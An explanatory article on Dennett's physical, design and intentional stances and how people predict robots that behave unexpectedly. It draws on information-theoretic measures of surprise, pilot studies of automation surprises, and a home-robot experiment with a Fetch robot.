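# The design stance and predictability: how people understand robots that behave unexpectedly

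## Three ways of predicting what a machine will do

The design stance is a strategy for predicting and explaining what something does by assuming that it has a certain design and will behave as designed. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named this strategy and set it beside two others, the physical stance and the intentional stance, which make different assumptions about the system. Researchers in human–robot interaction, the study of how people deal with robots, have adopted all three terms. The people they study face much the same problem that Dennett started from, since they have to predict what a machine will do when they mostly do not know its inner workings.

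Dennett introduced the stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. Robot researchers usually quote the description in *True Believers* (1981), an essay he reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

### The physical stance

A person who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett gave everyday examples, such as predicting that a branch will break off when the snow comes. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner is doing the same thing. This approach requires assuming only that the laws of nature hold, and scientists take it for granted that it would always work in principle. But predicting the behavior of a complicated object this way takes far more knowledge than anyone could have.

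Using the physical stance, a chess computer's opponent could in principle predict its reply by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its move. Dennett thought this pointless, because a computer has too many relevant physical variables for anyone to calculate. People therefore keep the physical stance mostly for breakdowns that have a single, easily found cause, such as a computer being unplugged or flooded. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, except in machines built to fail after a certain time.

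### The design stance

Someone who takes the design stance assumes that each part will perform its function, and ignores the materials and their condition. Dennett pointed out in 1981 that almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring after glancing at its exterior, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. They assume that its makers designed it to ring at the time set, and that it will keep running until then. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, give the example of a driver who expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake pedal, with no idea of what the molecules in the braking system are doing. The stance also extends to living things, as when a gardener relies on how a plant functions to predict that heavy pruning will produce denser foliage.

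The knowledge of the design required can be rough or detailed. An opponent who knew the chess computer's program could calculate its reply to any move by following the program's instructions. The calculation could stop at large components, such as a strategy generator and a component that tests the strategies' consequences, or go down to transistors and switches. The owner of an alarm clock has a much rougher idea of its design, usually guessed from how the clock looks.

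Design-stance predictions fail when the machine breaks down. In Dennett's example, only the physical stance can predict what an alarm clock will do when it is filled with liquid helium. Design-stance predictions can also fail while every part works, if the person misunderstands what the designers intended. This matters more for a robot than for a clock because a robot's appearance reveals less about what it was designed to do. A machine can also be too complex to predict from its design, and Dennett judged in 1971 that the best chess computers already were, even for their own designers.

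### The intentional stance

The chess player's only remaining practical option is to work out the best move available to the computer and expect the computer to make it. According to Dennett, the player assumes that the machine will function as designed and that its design is good enough for it to choose the most rational move. "Rational" here means only the best choice given certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules of the game and the information the machine has. Predicting moves this way means taking the intentional stance.

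In philosophy, "intentional" means "about something" rather than "on purpose". Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Beliefs, desires, hopes, fears and intentions to act are all intentional states in this sense.

In the 1981 essay Dennett set out the method as a series of steps. They are easy to follow with a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light has just come on, an example from Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*:

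1. Decide to treat the robot as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. It ought to believe that its battery is running down and that its docking station is in the kitchen.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, which desires it ought to have. It ought to want to recharge.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs. It will head for the kitchen.

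Dennett's rule for deciding which beliefs a system ought to have is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has given it the chance to learn. Attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how the system came to hold it. Suppose somebody moved the docking station from the kitchen to the hall while the robot was off. The robot has had no chance to learn of the move, so by this rule it still believes the dock is in the kitchen, and the owner should expect it to go there and not find the dock. Such predictions are good enough to act on. In Datteri's version of the example, the owner remembers putting a bin in front of the dock and moves the bin before the robot arrives.

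Dennett himself called intentional predictions precarious. The observer may not know what information or goals the machine has. There may be no single best action, or the machine may be better than the observer at finding it. A design flaw will also make the prediction fail, because someone who expects the best move cannot foresee a particular blunder. The method still rules out many possible actions. A typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and ruling out the rest helps a player even if they cannot predict the exact move. Datteri objects that Dennett never said exactly what rationality is, so two people who take the intentional stance towards the same robot may work out the rational action differently and expect different behaviour.

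### What makes a stance worth taking

Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic, so no stance is the correct one for a given object, and one person can switch among them without inconsistency. The intentional stance suits the chess computer's opponent, who can refuse to treat the computer as rational but will then have to "accept its checkmates". The design stance suits someone who wants to improve the program, and the physical stance suits someone repairing the computer.

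Choosing between the stances means trading effort against the risk of a wrong prediction. The physical stance requires the most knowledge and the fewest assumptions. The design stance lets a person skip nearly all of the physics, but only by assuming that nothing has broken. With the intentional stance, a person doesn't need to know the design either, but has to assume that it is a good one.

Predicting without physics can save an enormous amount of calculation, as Dennett illustrated in 1981 with a contest between a human and a Martian who predicts everything by physics. Both watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and ask her husband, who is apparently on his way home with his boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian,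 who reaches the same prediction only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction miles away that saves the car from a collision.

The intentional stance does not make some objects easier to predict. Dennett imagined crediting the lectern in his lecture room with the belief that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everybody knew that already. The thermostat is a milder case. Saying that it wants the room at a certain temperature does no harm, but anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behaviour just as well without crediting it with a desire.

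Where robots belong on this scale is an empirical question. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, expected the answer to vary with the robot, the person and the situation. They expected that people could do without the intentional stance in some cases as easily as they can with a thermostat, and could hardly manage without it in others. The vacuum cleaner on its way to the dock is probably near the thermostat's end of the scale. An owner who has read in the manual that the robot returns to its dock when its charge runs low will predict the same turn towards the kitchen without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

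### Treating a machine as if it had a mind

Taking the intentional stance does not require believing that the machine really has a mind. Dennett wrote in 1971 that doubts about whether the chess computer truly has beliefs are misplaced, because he had defined an intentional system only as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent who speaks instead of the computer's information store and goal specifications will do the same calculation and predict the same move. The prediction does not depend on whether the computer is conscious or has moral standing.

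Robot researchers have generally kept this "as if" reading. Marchesi and colleagues note that a person can take the intentional stance towards a robot that has no true intentionality. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe the position of social robots as ambiguous because they do not have beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, yet engineers may program them to act as though they did.

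In 1981 Dennett described his later position as a "milder sort of realism", although Datteri calls the theory instrumentalist, meaning that it treats beliefs and desires only as tools of calculation. Dennett argued that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it then succeeds is an objective fact. In his view, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He was willing to grant even a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. He saw no "magic moment" at which a device passes from having so few beliefs to really having a picture of the world inside it, and he placed household robots somewhere between the thermostat and the human being.

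These later claims belong to a theory of what belief is. The owner who moves the bin out of the way does not have to accept or reject them, because the "as if" reading is enough to predict what the machine will do.

### Folk psychology, theory of mind and anthropomorphism

Writers on robots often confuse the intentional stance with other ideas about minds. Thellman and Ziemke tried to separate them, borrowing a distinction from the psychologists Griffin and Baron-Cohen. *Folk psychology* is all the ideas ordinary people have about minds, including ideas about beliefs, desires, pains, moods and character traits, rules of thumb such as "tired people are irritable", and the common belief that robots do not have minds. *Theory of mind* is the narrower ability to attribute a particular individual's behaviour to mental states. The intentional stance is the use of these ideas to predict what the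 individual will do. Dennett compared it to a craft, as distinct from the theory people give when they talk about the craft.

A well-known test for children illustrates the difference between theory of mind and the intentional stance. A character called Sally sees an object in one place and leaves, and somebody moves the object before she comes back. The child has to say where Sally will look. A child who names the new place fails the test of theory of mind, because they have missed that Sally's belief is out of date. But the child may still have explained Sally's behaviour by a belief and a desire, which Marchesi and colleagues count as taking the intentional stance. They conclude that the two need different experiments. A test of theory of mind compares one mental state with another, such as a true belief with a false one, while a test of the intentional stance has to compare that stance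 with the design stance or the physical stance.

*Anthropomorphism*, crediting a nonhuman thing with humanlike mental states or traits, is the broadest of these terms. A user who explains a robot's behaviour by human motives and desires is anthropomorphising it, as Schellen and Wykowska acknowledge, but people also anthropomorphise in many ways that don't involve prediction, such as naming a vacuum cleaner and finding it cheerful. Dennett accepted that his own strategy was a kind of anthropomorphising, but thought it "conceptually innocent". He argued that an observer who applied it to creatures on a distant planet would carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and that the creatures need not share any human hopes, pleasures or foibles.

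*Mental state attribution* is also distinct from the intentional stance, though Datteri argues that research on robots has tended to treat them as the same. A person might think that the vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, and apply a simple rule that when it has that desire and that belief, it turns towards that room. The rule gives a prediction whether or not anyone considers the turn rational. The same person could add a rule that under some conditions the robot spins round once and stops. Datteri calls this way of thinking a mentalistic design stance, and suggests that it may come naturally to people who see robots as mechanical but also as having goals. It differs from the intentional stance because it does not assume rationality. Philosophers disagree about whether people make that assumption even when they interpret one another.

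Similar confusions affect the questions researchers ask. Thellman and Ziemke distinguish four: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. An answer to one does not settle the others. People watching a cartoon say that Donald Duck is chasing two chipmunks because he is angry about stolen popcorn, yet they know he has no mental states. Someone who describes a robot's behaviour in mental terms may likewise deny, if asked, that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke considered the question about prediction the central one, and found in 2019 that researchers had largely left it unexamined. To answer it, an experimenter has to record what people expect a robot to do and show that the expectation came from a mental state they had ascribed to it, but most studies had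 recorded only which mental states people ascribed.

### When predictions fail

According to Dennett, when a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first suspect they were wrong about what the other party knows (he must not have heard, he must not know English) or how much each goal matters to him. They question his rationality only later. Similarly, if the vacuum cleaner turns away from the kitchen with its battery low, an observer can still treat it as rational by supposing, as Datteri suggests, that it believes there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. Each such adjustment makes the next prediction more cumbersome. If the failures continue, Dennett thought, the observer eventually stops assuming rationality and goes back to predicting from the design.

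If stances are justified by how well they predict behaviour, it is unclear how unpredictable behaviour should affect them. Dennett's account suggests that failure should lead people to explain a machine by its mechanism rather than by a mind. But Marchesi and colleagues describe a case where the opposite happens. A smartphone owner takes the design stance towards the beep that announces a message, but may switch to the intentional stance when the voice assistant gives a wrong answer, and even ask the phone why it is so stupid. It is unclear whether a stance that people adopt because a machine has surprised them helps them predict what it will do next, or only makes it seem easier to predict.

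## What it means for a robot to be unpredictable

Researchers have called a robot unpredictable when its behaviour is random, when it follows a rule the observer does not know, when it does something the observer did not expect, and when its user cannot control what it does. One robot may fit all four descriptions, but each can hold without the others, and the remedies differ. For example, longer observation helps someone learn a robot's rule, but it does not help them predict random choices.

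### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

A robot's behaviour is random if neither its past actions nor its surroundings help predict which of several things it will do next. For example, a toy robot might answer every question by drawing a random number, saying yes half the time and no half the time. Its owner could listen for a week and learn only those proportions. Few machines are strictly random. In *Real Patterns*, an essay on when a pattern in noisy data counts as real, Dennett (1991) notes that the "random number generator" in most computers is a short program, and that anyone with a description of it can produce the same digits.

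A robot that follows a regular rule can look erratic to someone who does not know the rule. In *Do as I say*, Mubin and Bartneck (2015) had participants steer a LEGO robot through a shooting game with spoken commands, while a hidden experimenter worked the controls. In one condition the robot turned left every time a participant told it to turn right. Because the error was consistent, Mubin and Bartneck classed this robot as highly predictable, and some participants eventually stopped using the faulty command. In another condition the robot carried out three in every ten commands wrongly, following a random order that the experimenters had generated beforehand and used for every participant. The experimenters therefore knew which commands would fail, but participants had no way of telling.

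People also call a robot unpredictable when it breaks an expectation they already held. If a vacuum cleaner has returned to its dock every evening for a year, its owner will be surprised when it stops in the hallway, but a visitor who has never seen it will not. For *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), a set of experiments on why people credit machines with minds, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues asked students how often their computers malfunctioned. They treated malfunctions as unpredictable behaviour because most people expect a computer to work. But a computer that freezes whenever it wakes from sleep malfunctions often, and its owner can predict when. According to Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, engineers who plan robot movements also define predictability in terms of expectation. They call a motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects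 once they know the robot's goal.

Lack of control is also different from unpredictability. In another experiment, Waytz and colleagues described 30 robotic gadgets to participants, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. To check that the vaguer description made a gadget seem unpredictable, the experimenters asked participants how much control they would have over it. The average rating was 2.85 out of 7 for the gadgets described as unpredictable and 5.11 for the rest. But a lawnmower robot that starts at six every morning and has no off switch is easy to predict even though its owner can't control it, and a robot that wanders at random until someone presses a stop button is hard to predict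 but can be controlled.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured an event's surprise by how improbable it seemed beforehand. If an observer gave the event a probability of *p*, its surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A robot's answer therefore carries 0.32 bits of surprise if the observer gave it a probability of 80%, 1 bit at 50%, and 2.32 bits at 20%.

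*Entropy* is the average surprise for an observer who knows the right probabilities. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, define it as

*H* = −Σ Pr(*x*) log₂ Pr(*x*)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *x*. For a robot that says yes and no equally often, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit per answer. For one that says yes 80% of the time, it gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. (Waytz and colleagues used answers in these proportions in an experiment with museum visitors.)

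Entropy is related to how often a person can guess right, but the two are not the same. Nobody can do better than 50% with the first robot. With the second, a person who always guesses "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Someone who matches the robot's proportions by guessing "yes" on a random 80% of occasions will be right only 68% of the time, because most of their "no" guesses will be wrong.

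### Why predictability depends on the observer

A robot might repeat the sequence yes, yes, no, whatever anyone asks it. An observer who has only counted its answers knows that two thirds of them are yes, and for this observer the entropy is 0.92 bits. An observer who has also noticed what follows each answer knows that a yes always follows a no, but that after a yes both answers are equally likely, so the average uncertainty is 0.67 bits. An observer who knows the rule needs to hear at most two answers to find their place in the cycle. After that they can predict every answer, so their uncertainty is 0 bits.

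| The robot's answers | What the observer believes | Average surprise per answer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% yes | 50% yes | 1 bit | 50% |
| Random, 80% yes | 80% yes | 0.72 bits | 80% |
| Yes, yes, no, repeated | Two thirds yes, in no known order | 0.92 bits | 67% |
| Yes, yes, no, repeated | How often each answer follows each other answer | 0.67 bits | 67% |
| Yes, yes, no, repeated | The rule and the place in the cycle | 0 bits | 100% |
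| Random, 50% yes | 80% yes | 1.32 bits | 50% |

The robot is the same in all three middle rows, and only the observer's model of it changes. Calling a robot predictable therefore tells us little unless we also specify the observer. Crutchfield and Feldman make the general point that any regularity an observer misses looks like randomness to that observer.

They list several other ways a process can look random. Disturbances too small to notice may grow until they change the outcome, as when a wheel slips on a rug and sends a vacuum cleaner round the other side of a chair. The observer may describe the behaviour in terms that hide its regularity, or may have too few observations or inaccurate ones. The calculation needed to predict the behaviour may also be too hard, which was Dennett's reason for not predicting a chess computer from its program. Most of these sources of randomness depend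 on the observer, so an observer with better information or equipment could reduce them.

Predictability also depends partly on the robot itself. In *Synchronizing to the Environment*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) use the term *entropy rate* for the randomness that remains however much of a system's behaviour an observer takes into account. The entropy rate is 0 for the robot that repeats yes, yes, no, and 1 bit for the robot that answers at random in equal proportions.

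An observer can also assume more structure than there is, which Crutchfield and Feldman call "false predictability". In the last row of the table, for example, a user expects 80% yes from a robot that answers yes or no at random with equal probability. Half the answers are yes, which surprise the user by 0.32 bits, and half are no, which surprise them by 2.32 bits, so the average is 1.32 bits. Someone who knows the robot is random would average 1 bit, so the wrong model adds 0.32 bits. The user always guesses "yes" and expects to be right 80% of the time, but is right half the time, as often as someone who knows the robot is random.

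Average surprise still misses part of what people mean when they say a robot did something unexpected. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) criticises Shannon's measure for using how unlikely an event is as a proxy for how unexpected it is. An alternative, *Bayesian surprise*, measures how far an event changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose two people each think a robot's next answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One knows that it answers at random, while the other knows that it gives one answer 80% of the time, but not which one. When the robot says yes, both experience 1 bit of Shannon surprise. The first person has learned nothing about how the robot answers, so their Bayesian surprise is zero. The second now thinks there is an 80% chance that yes is the robot's usual answer, up from 50%, so their Bayesian surprise is about 0.3 bits.

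Bayesian surprise has its own weakness. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) notes that the more evidence a person has, the less a new event changes their beliefs. After a robot vacuum cleaner has returned to its dock successfully for a year, a single failure hardly changes the owner's estimate of its reliability, even though the failure may astonish them.

### Useful patterns in noisy behaviour

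A way of predicting can be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. Dennett argued for this in *Real Patterns* with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black bars, and added random noise at rates from 1% to 50%. The bars are still easy to see at 25% noise, but at 50% nobody can distinguish the picture from pure noise.

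Dennett based his definition of a pattern on an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Data are random if no description of them is shorter than a complete list, which for these pictures takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a pattern. "Five black bars, except at the following dots" is shorter as long as there are not too many exceptions. The entropy formula gives roughly the number of bits needed to list the exceptions. If the program prints 1% of the dots in the wrong colour, listing them takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730, which is still fewer than 900, and at 50% it takes the full 900.

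On this definition, a pattern can be real even if a quarter of the data contradict it. It can also be real if nobody has found it, as long as a shorter description of the data exists. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) likewise treats regularity and randomness as separate properties that often occur together, so high entropy does not rule out an underlying regularity. A robot may be hard to predict from one moment to the next and still have habits that its owner can rely on.

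Dennett then imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in a noisy series. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and chooses odds that allow for many errors. Brown has found further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and so is wrong only about 5% of the time. But Brown's predictions take a lot of work, and Jones can place more bets at good odds in the meantime, so both can get rich. Which method suits a person better depends on how quickly they can spot the pattern, how dangerous a mistake would be, and how much effort they can spare for the calculation.

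Choosing a stance involves the same trade-off, as Dennett showed with John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each on or off, and one fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Someone who applies the rule cell by cell is taking the physical stance and will never make a wrong prediction. But some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves across the grid, and another shape, an "eater", can consume it in four steps. Someone who predicts in terms of gliders and eaters is taking the design stance. This requires far less calculation, but the predictions are only usually right, because stray debris can break a glider.

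In principle, a very large arrangement of these objects could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could then take the intentional stance and predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. This adds the risk that the prediction fails because the program plays badly. Nothing in this world is random, so every wrong prediction comes from the observer's choice of a simpler description.

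One failed prediction is therefore a poor reason to give up a stance. Suppose a vacuum cleaner with a low charge returns to its dock nine times out of ten, and gets stuck or misreads a sensor the tenth time. An owner who takes the design stance is wrong one time in ten, and can probably live with that. A technician might halve the error rate by reading the sensor log, but few owners would go to that trouble to predict where their vacuum cleaner will be. For an industrial arm that could injure someone, an error rate of one in ten would be far too high, and the extra work would be worth it.

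But dismissing failures as noise can become an excuse. Dennett allowed that two interpretations of the same person could have equally good records overall and still differ on an important decision. Defenders of the one that turned out wrong could then count the miss as one of its expected errors. He did not think this protected an interpretation whose defenders have to attribute ever stranger beliefs to the person to explain its failures. A high error rate is also a reason to give up an interpretation. If the vacuum cleaner begins to miss its dock half the time, the owner's rule predicts whether it will get there no better than a coin toss, and the owner should look for another pattern.

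### Predicting well and feeling able to predict

Studies of robots need to distinguish two measures of predictability. *Predictive accuracy* is how often a person's forecasts of a system's next action come true. *Felt predictability* is how predictable the system seems to that person, however accurate their forecasts are. The two can differ because people can sense order in events without being able to predict them. Followers of astrology, for example, think they see an elaborate system of patterns in events, but Dennett observed that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021), in *I See What You Did There*, make a similar distinction between being able to predict a robot's actions and regarding predictability as one of its attributes.

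How predictable a robot seems can differ in either direction from how well a person can predict it. A user who expects a robot to say yes 80% of the time, when it actually answers at random, may find it fairly predictable, at least at first, while guessing no better than chance. A participant who has learned that the LEGO robot turns left on the command "turn right" can predict the turn every time but may still call the robot erratic because it disobeys the command.

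Questionnaires mostly measure how predictable a robot feels. Mubin and Bartneck used a single question with a five-point scale. Participants rated the consistent robots as more predictable than the inconsistent ones, from which Mubin and Bartneck concluded that participants had judged the robots correctly. The ratings show that people noticed the difference, but not that anyone who drove an inconsistent robot could have said which command it would get wrong next. The experimenters also recorded how long the game took and how long participants waited between commands, but neither measure required participants to predict what the robot would do.

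Predictability ratings can also differ between robots whose answers have the same entropy. Museum visitors in Waytz and colleagues' experiment gave an average predictability rating of 3.79 out of 5 to a robot that said no 80% of the time, but 2.88 to one that said yes 80% of the time. Someone who always guessed the more common answer would have been right 80% of the time with either robot. Waytz and colleagues suggested that "no" may have been the right answer to more of the visitors' questions. If so, the visitors were partly rating whether the answers made sense.

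To measure predictive accuracy, researchers ask people what the robot will do next and compare their forecasts with what it does. The score also needs a baseline, because a person can be right 80% of the time about a robot that says yes 80% of the time by always guessing "yes". The same score with the robot that repeats yes, yes, no would show that the person had noticed something about the order of its answers. Asking people how confident they are in each forecast would also show whether the robot seems more predictable to them than it is.

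## Why the design stance fails when a machine departs from its specification

A *specification* is the designers' statement, written or implied, of what a system should do in given conditions. People who take the design stance rely on the specification, usually without having seen it, so their predictions fail when the machine does something else. How much this matters depends on what other methods they have. Dennett's account of the three stances suggests an argument that they have none:

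1. People predict machines mainly by assuming that they work as designed.
2. That assumption gives no prediction of what a machine will do when it departs from its design.
3. Predicting from a machine's physical make-up takes more knowledge and effort than users can spare.
4. Treating the machine as a rational agent helps only if it acts rationally on beliefs and desires that the user can guess.
5. So when a machine behaves erratically, in ways its designers did not specify, its users have no working method for predicting it.

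Clocks, airliners and a household robot provide evidence on the first three premises. The fourth depends on experiments that test whether attributing a mind to a machine helps people predict its behavior.

### Do people assume that machines work as designed?

Premise 1 is Dennett's observation about everyday habits, not an experimental result. In 1971 he wrote that people generally take the design stance towards mechanical objects. His example was a typist who expects a bell to ring as the typewriter carriage nears the margin. He added the condition "provided the machine is in working order", which the typist would probably leave unspoken.

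The premise is hard to test because, as Schellen and Wykowska explain, researchers have no reliable way to tell which stance a person has taken. One team let people interact briefly with a remote-controlled chair, then asked them which of Dennett's stances they had adopted. To answer, participants had to understand Dennett's terms and observe their own reasoning, which people do badly. A questionnaire by Marchesi and colleagues avoids both problems by showing photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, and offering two descriptions of each scene. In one item, iCub looks at three coins it has just received, and participants choose between "iCub thinks it deserves more" and "iCub is counting". Their choice shows which description they prefer, but not how they would predict the behavior of a robot in front of them.

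Premise 1 also leaves out a simple alternative to the design stance, which is to predict from past behavior. If a vacuum cleaner has returned to its dock every evening for a year, its owner can expect it to do so tonight just because it always has, without assuming anything about its design. Both methods give the same prediction while the machine works, so watching the owner will not reveal which one they are using. Their predictions differ only when the machine has a regular fault.

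### Specification and expectation

A machine can depart from its specification without surprising its user, and it can surprise its user without departing from its specification.

| | The user expects the behaviour | The user does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the specification** | An alarm clock rings at the time set | An airliner's flight computer changes mode without a command from the pilots |
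| **Outside the specification** | A clock is five minutes slow, as it has been for years | An alarm clock stops during the night |

When a machine works normally, the design stance gives accurate predictions with little effort, as it does for the owner of a working alarm clock. The slow clock always departs from its specification, yet its owner can predict exactly what it will show, such as five to seven at seven o'clock. The owner learned to subtract five minutes by comparing the clock with others, not from its design, which fits premise 2. They still use the design stance, because they assume that the hands advance at the proper rate, but they add a correction drawn from experience. A visitor who doesn't know about the correction will think it is five minutes earlier than it is. Behaviour outside the specification is therefore unpredictable only if it is irregular or the user has not had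 time to learn the pattern.

The alarm clock that stops during the night has truly malfunctioned. Its owner expected it to ring at seven, and oversleeps. How well they can predict its behavior afterwards depends on the fault. A clock with a flat battery will stay silent until somebody replaces the battery, but one with a loose wire may start and stop in no order that the owner can find. The argument is about cases like the loose wire.

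Even here, premise 2 is too strong, because a machine's design limits what it can do when it breaks. A faulty alarm clock may ring at three in the morning or not ring at all, but it will not wash the dishes. We can't predict from the design which of the possible failures will happen, or when.

A machine can also be unpredictable while doing exactly what its designers intended. An electronic die should show each number from one to six equally often and in no particular order, which gives about 2.58 bits of entropy per roll. Someone who knows only the design will guess one roll in six correctly. The design stance still works here, because a user who adopts it knows the right odds and knows that there is no pattern to look for. A broken die that showed six on every roll would be much easier to predict than a working one.

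### When a machine works as designed and still surprises its users

The flight computer in the table comes from research on airline pilots. Many airliners have a flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. In *vertical speed* mode, it holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot has chosen. If that rate takes the airspeed outside its target range, the computer switches to *level change* mode, which keeps the speed safe. The rate of climb or descent may then change sharply, although no pilot has touched the controls.

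*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) is a handbook chapter on this kind of problem. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses "automation surprise" for any situation in which an automatic flight system surprises the crew by what it does or fails to do. Much of the evidence comes from studies that Sarter and Woods described in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), a report for NASA.

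Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Experience with similar aircraft seemed to help. Of the 19 pilots who had flown a computerised cockpit before, 11% said there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 54% of those who had not.

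Twenty-eight of the pilots' reports described mode changes that the crew had not commanded. In another 25, pilots could not picture the descent path that the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. One crew levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, as air traffic control had instructed, but did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft did not descend. By the time they had worked out why, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. After they started the descent themselves, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

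Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to do so. The survey therefore shows what kinds of surprise occur, but not how often. To see how pilots dealt with such situations, Sarter and Woods had 20 volunteers fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and the other six were finishing their training. During the flight, the experimenters set tasks and asked questions based on problems reported in the survey and observed in training sessions.

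Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switched on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, though three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

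The experimenters also asked what the computer would do if a pilot chose too steep a climb in vertical speed mode. All six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots didn't know that it would change mode. These results show that a professional can fly an aircraft for hundreds of hours without learning some of what its designers built into it. They don't measure how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose misunderstandings.

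Sarter and Woods attribute much of the trouble to gaps in the pilots' *mental models*, their working pictures of how a system operates and what it will do next. According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a user's mental model has gaps, the automation acts without having just been instructed to, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which may leave them little time to correct it. Pilots asked "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" When Woods and Sarter presented such cases to designers, one reply was that the system had "performed as designed". This was often true, but it did not help a pilot who did not know that part of the design.

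The aviation research is therefore poor evidence for premise 2, since in most of these cases the machine was working as designed. It shows that the design stance can fail even then, because users know only part of the specification. Training can fill those gaps, but it can't teach a pilot to predict a random fault.

Researchers also disagree about whether to focus on the pilot's mental model. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two opposed approaches to preventing these surprises: judging an individual's thinking against a standard, and treating making sense of the situation as something people and equipment do together. Woods and Sarter lean towards the second, since they describe automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination and object to blaming either the crew or the automation alone. On this view, better displays may prevent a surprise even if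 the pilots' knowledge of the design stays the same.

### A robot that stopped and turned round

Unlike pilots, most people who meet a robot have neither a manual nor months of training. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a home set up for experiments, asked 38 people to help tidy away cups, which a wheeled robot called Fetch collected in a basket and took to the kitchen. The researchers were testing whether people would think differently of the robot if it sped up and slowed down more gradually. The participants' ratings showed no clear difference, but the robot had problems that had not appeared in the trial runs.

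Before each journey, Fetch tilted its head up and down, which moved a depth camera, while its software calculated a path. The calculation normally took a second or two, but sometimes it took much longer, and the robot stayed in place and kept nodding. If the software found no path within 25 seconds, it started a recovery routine that turned the robot on the spot. Thirty-one of the 38 participants saw at least one long pause, recovery turn or other problem.

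It is unclear whether this behaviour was within the specification. Somebody had written the recovery routine to get a stuck robot moving again, probably without considering how it would look to a bystander. But the people running the experiment had not planned for the turn and called it a breakdown. It met the specification of the navigation software but not that of a robot that carries cups to the kitchen. Many robots combine software from several sources, so what counts as a malfunction can depend on whose intentions we consider.

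After every round, participants wrote down how they thought the robot had handled the task. They explained similar pauses in different ways. One wrote that the robot had "checked surroundings very well", another that it seemed to need more time to decide, and a third that it seemed slightly confused. A fourth found it more unpredictable, as if it could not sense its environment as well. One participant thought the robot paused before raising its body because it was adjusting to the height of their hands, although it rose by the same 10 centimetres for everyone. After several recovery turns in one round, a participant wrote that the robot seemed to have lost control.

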